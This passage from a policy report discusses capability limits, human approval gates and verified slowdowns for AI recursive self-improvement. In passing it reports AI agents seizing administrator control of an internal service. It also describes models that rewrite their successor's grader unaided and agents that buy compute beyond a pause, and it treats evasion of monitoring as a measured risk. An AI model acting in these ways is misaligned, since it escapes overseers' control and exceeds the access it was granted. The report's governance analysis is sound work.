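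Older models illustrate the first drawback. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 had a loss of about 0.902 and scored 149. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He and Pachocki disagree less than they appear to, since Pachocki also proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

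Labs would also need a common way to calculate loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same text, one that splits it into 1,000 tokens averages 0.90 per token, and one that splits it into 1,300 averages 0.69. The second model would be inside Pachocki's danger zone even though it predicts the text no better than the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

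Larsen and colleagues worry more about deliberate gaming. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would have to inspect training data and algorithms to catch subtler ones. Labs could also keep discovering better methods without using them, and AI could then advance very quickly when the limit ended or if someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and labs could improve it later. They would like it much more if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods.

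### Decide which changes need a person

A capability limit doesn't determine what an AI system below that limit may do to its successor. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on this with an $875,000 grant, because there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* aims to find usable risk thresholds and to work out with developers and governments who should respond when a system crosses one. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the project's series, discusses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

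The same model can be harmless in one configuration and risky in another. Gong and colleagues propose comparing configurations by how long a change lasts, what the system can change, and how much of the process it runs without outside intervention. A model that corrects its own answer within one conversation scores low on all three. The same model scores high on all three if it can rewrite the grader for its successor and put the new version into use by itself.

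The Economic Observer essay proposes five levels of regulation based on a similar idea. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their thresholds on capability and catastrophic risk without regulating the separate steps of the loop.

| Level | What AI does | What the scheme requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
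| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources, compulsory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international assessment for any experiment |

People would have to approve every major change before deployment, and no single system would be allowed to run every step from proposal to evaluation. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent would probably put its research at level 3, since AI leads part of the work but not most of it. At that level, the company would need outside tests now, without waiting for anyone to establish whether progress had doubled.

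Ginns and colleagues apply their gates to individual actions. Before a project starts, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work goes ahead at full speed, but a change to the successor's training or tests needs a written case and a person's approval. Creating or promoting a successor always needs approval. Any monitor can freeze a run, and only a person on the outside panel can release it, so the company can't overrule a stop that costs it money.

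This uses scarce human attention better than reviewing everything, but it has weaknesses. People have to predict which actions will matter, and many small changes in the routine tier could add up to a large one. An approver who relies on the research model's written case may approve whatever sounds convincing. The gateway itself could also contain a flaw, and OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a shared internal service that was supposed to be safe. Ginns and colleagues tested their structure on paper against five hypothetical incidents and judged that it would stop three before they took effect. Their structure would need a new government body, whereas existing laws on internal use mostly require companies to publish frameworks and report risks.

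### Slow down together

All of these checks would work better if people had more time. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards that a developer must meet before continuing. He thinks those standards should then become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Gizmodo reports that in June 2026 OpenAI also called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary.

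Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced labs in more than one country would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic says one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab was ahead.

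Verification is the hardest condition to meet. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, they use general-purpose hardware, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. A simple calculation shows how good detection would have to be. If a lab gains G by cheating undetected and loses L if the others find out, honesty pays only when the chance of detection is above

G / (G + L)

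If the gain is nine times the loss, detection has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Larger penalties would lower that figure only if the other parties were willing to impose them on one of the world's most valuable companies.

Game theory doesn't rule out cooperation, however. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper on these conditions, describes work by MIT and Columbia researchers that found slowdowns among rivals possible with enough trust and transparency. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a lab's choice when a rival faces the same one, but argues that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes. Without one, it is hard to say how much either lab would gain by cheating.

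In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a more concrete way to verify a slowdown. Companies would log all their computing work, auditors would check the logs, and each company would publish what share went to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. This would prevent the substitution of one model for another that followed OpenAI's restriction on Astra, because moving work between models would not change the total for capabilities research.

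Cotra's formula for algorithmic progress gives a rough idea of the effect. If researchers' labour stays the same and the cut applies equally to experiments, progress would continue at about

√(20 / 66) ≈ 0.55

of its previous rate. A 70 percent cut would therefore fall well short of stopping research, though AI agents also need computing power, so the labour might shrink too. Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too easy to cheat, but think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, a company at the 20 percent limit could actually be using 26, nearly a third more than it had agreed.

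Anthropic warns that a slowdown could also leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least careful developers catch up. Pachocki thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems, but says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes one such danger, raised by OpenAI's Dean Ball, of agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. A pause among companies would not bind these agents. However, both objections are much weaker against a verified agreement that includes the main competitors than against one lab stopping alone.

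Governments have not come close to such an agreement. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

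Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). Countries have not yet agreed on a text.

Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), says it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the compact could reach the two most important countries missing from the Paris Call. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international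 principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain could therefore be left waiting for other governments before it passes its own binding rules.
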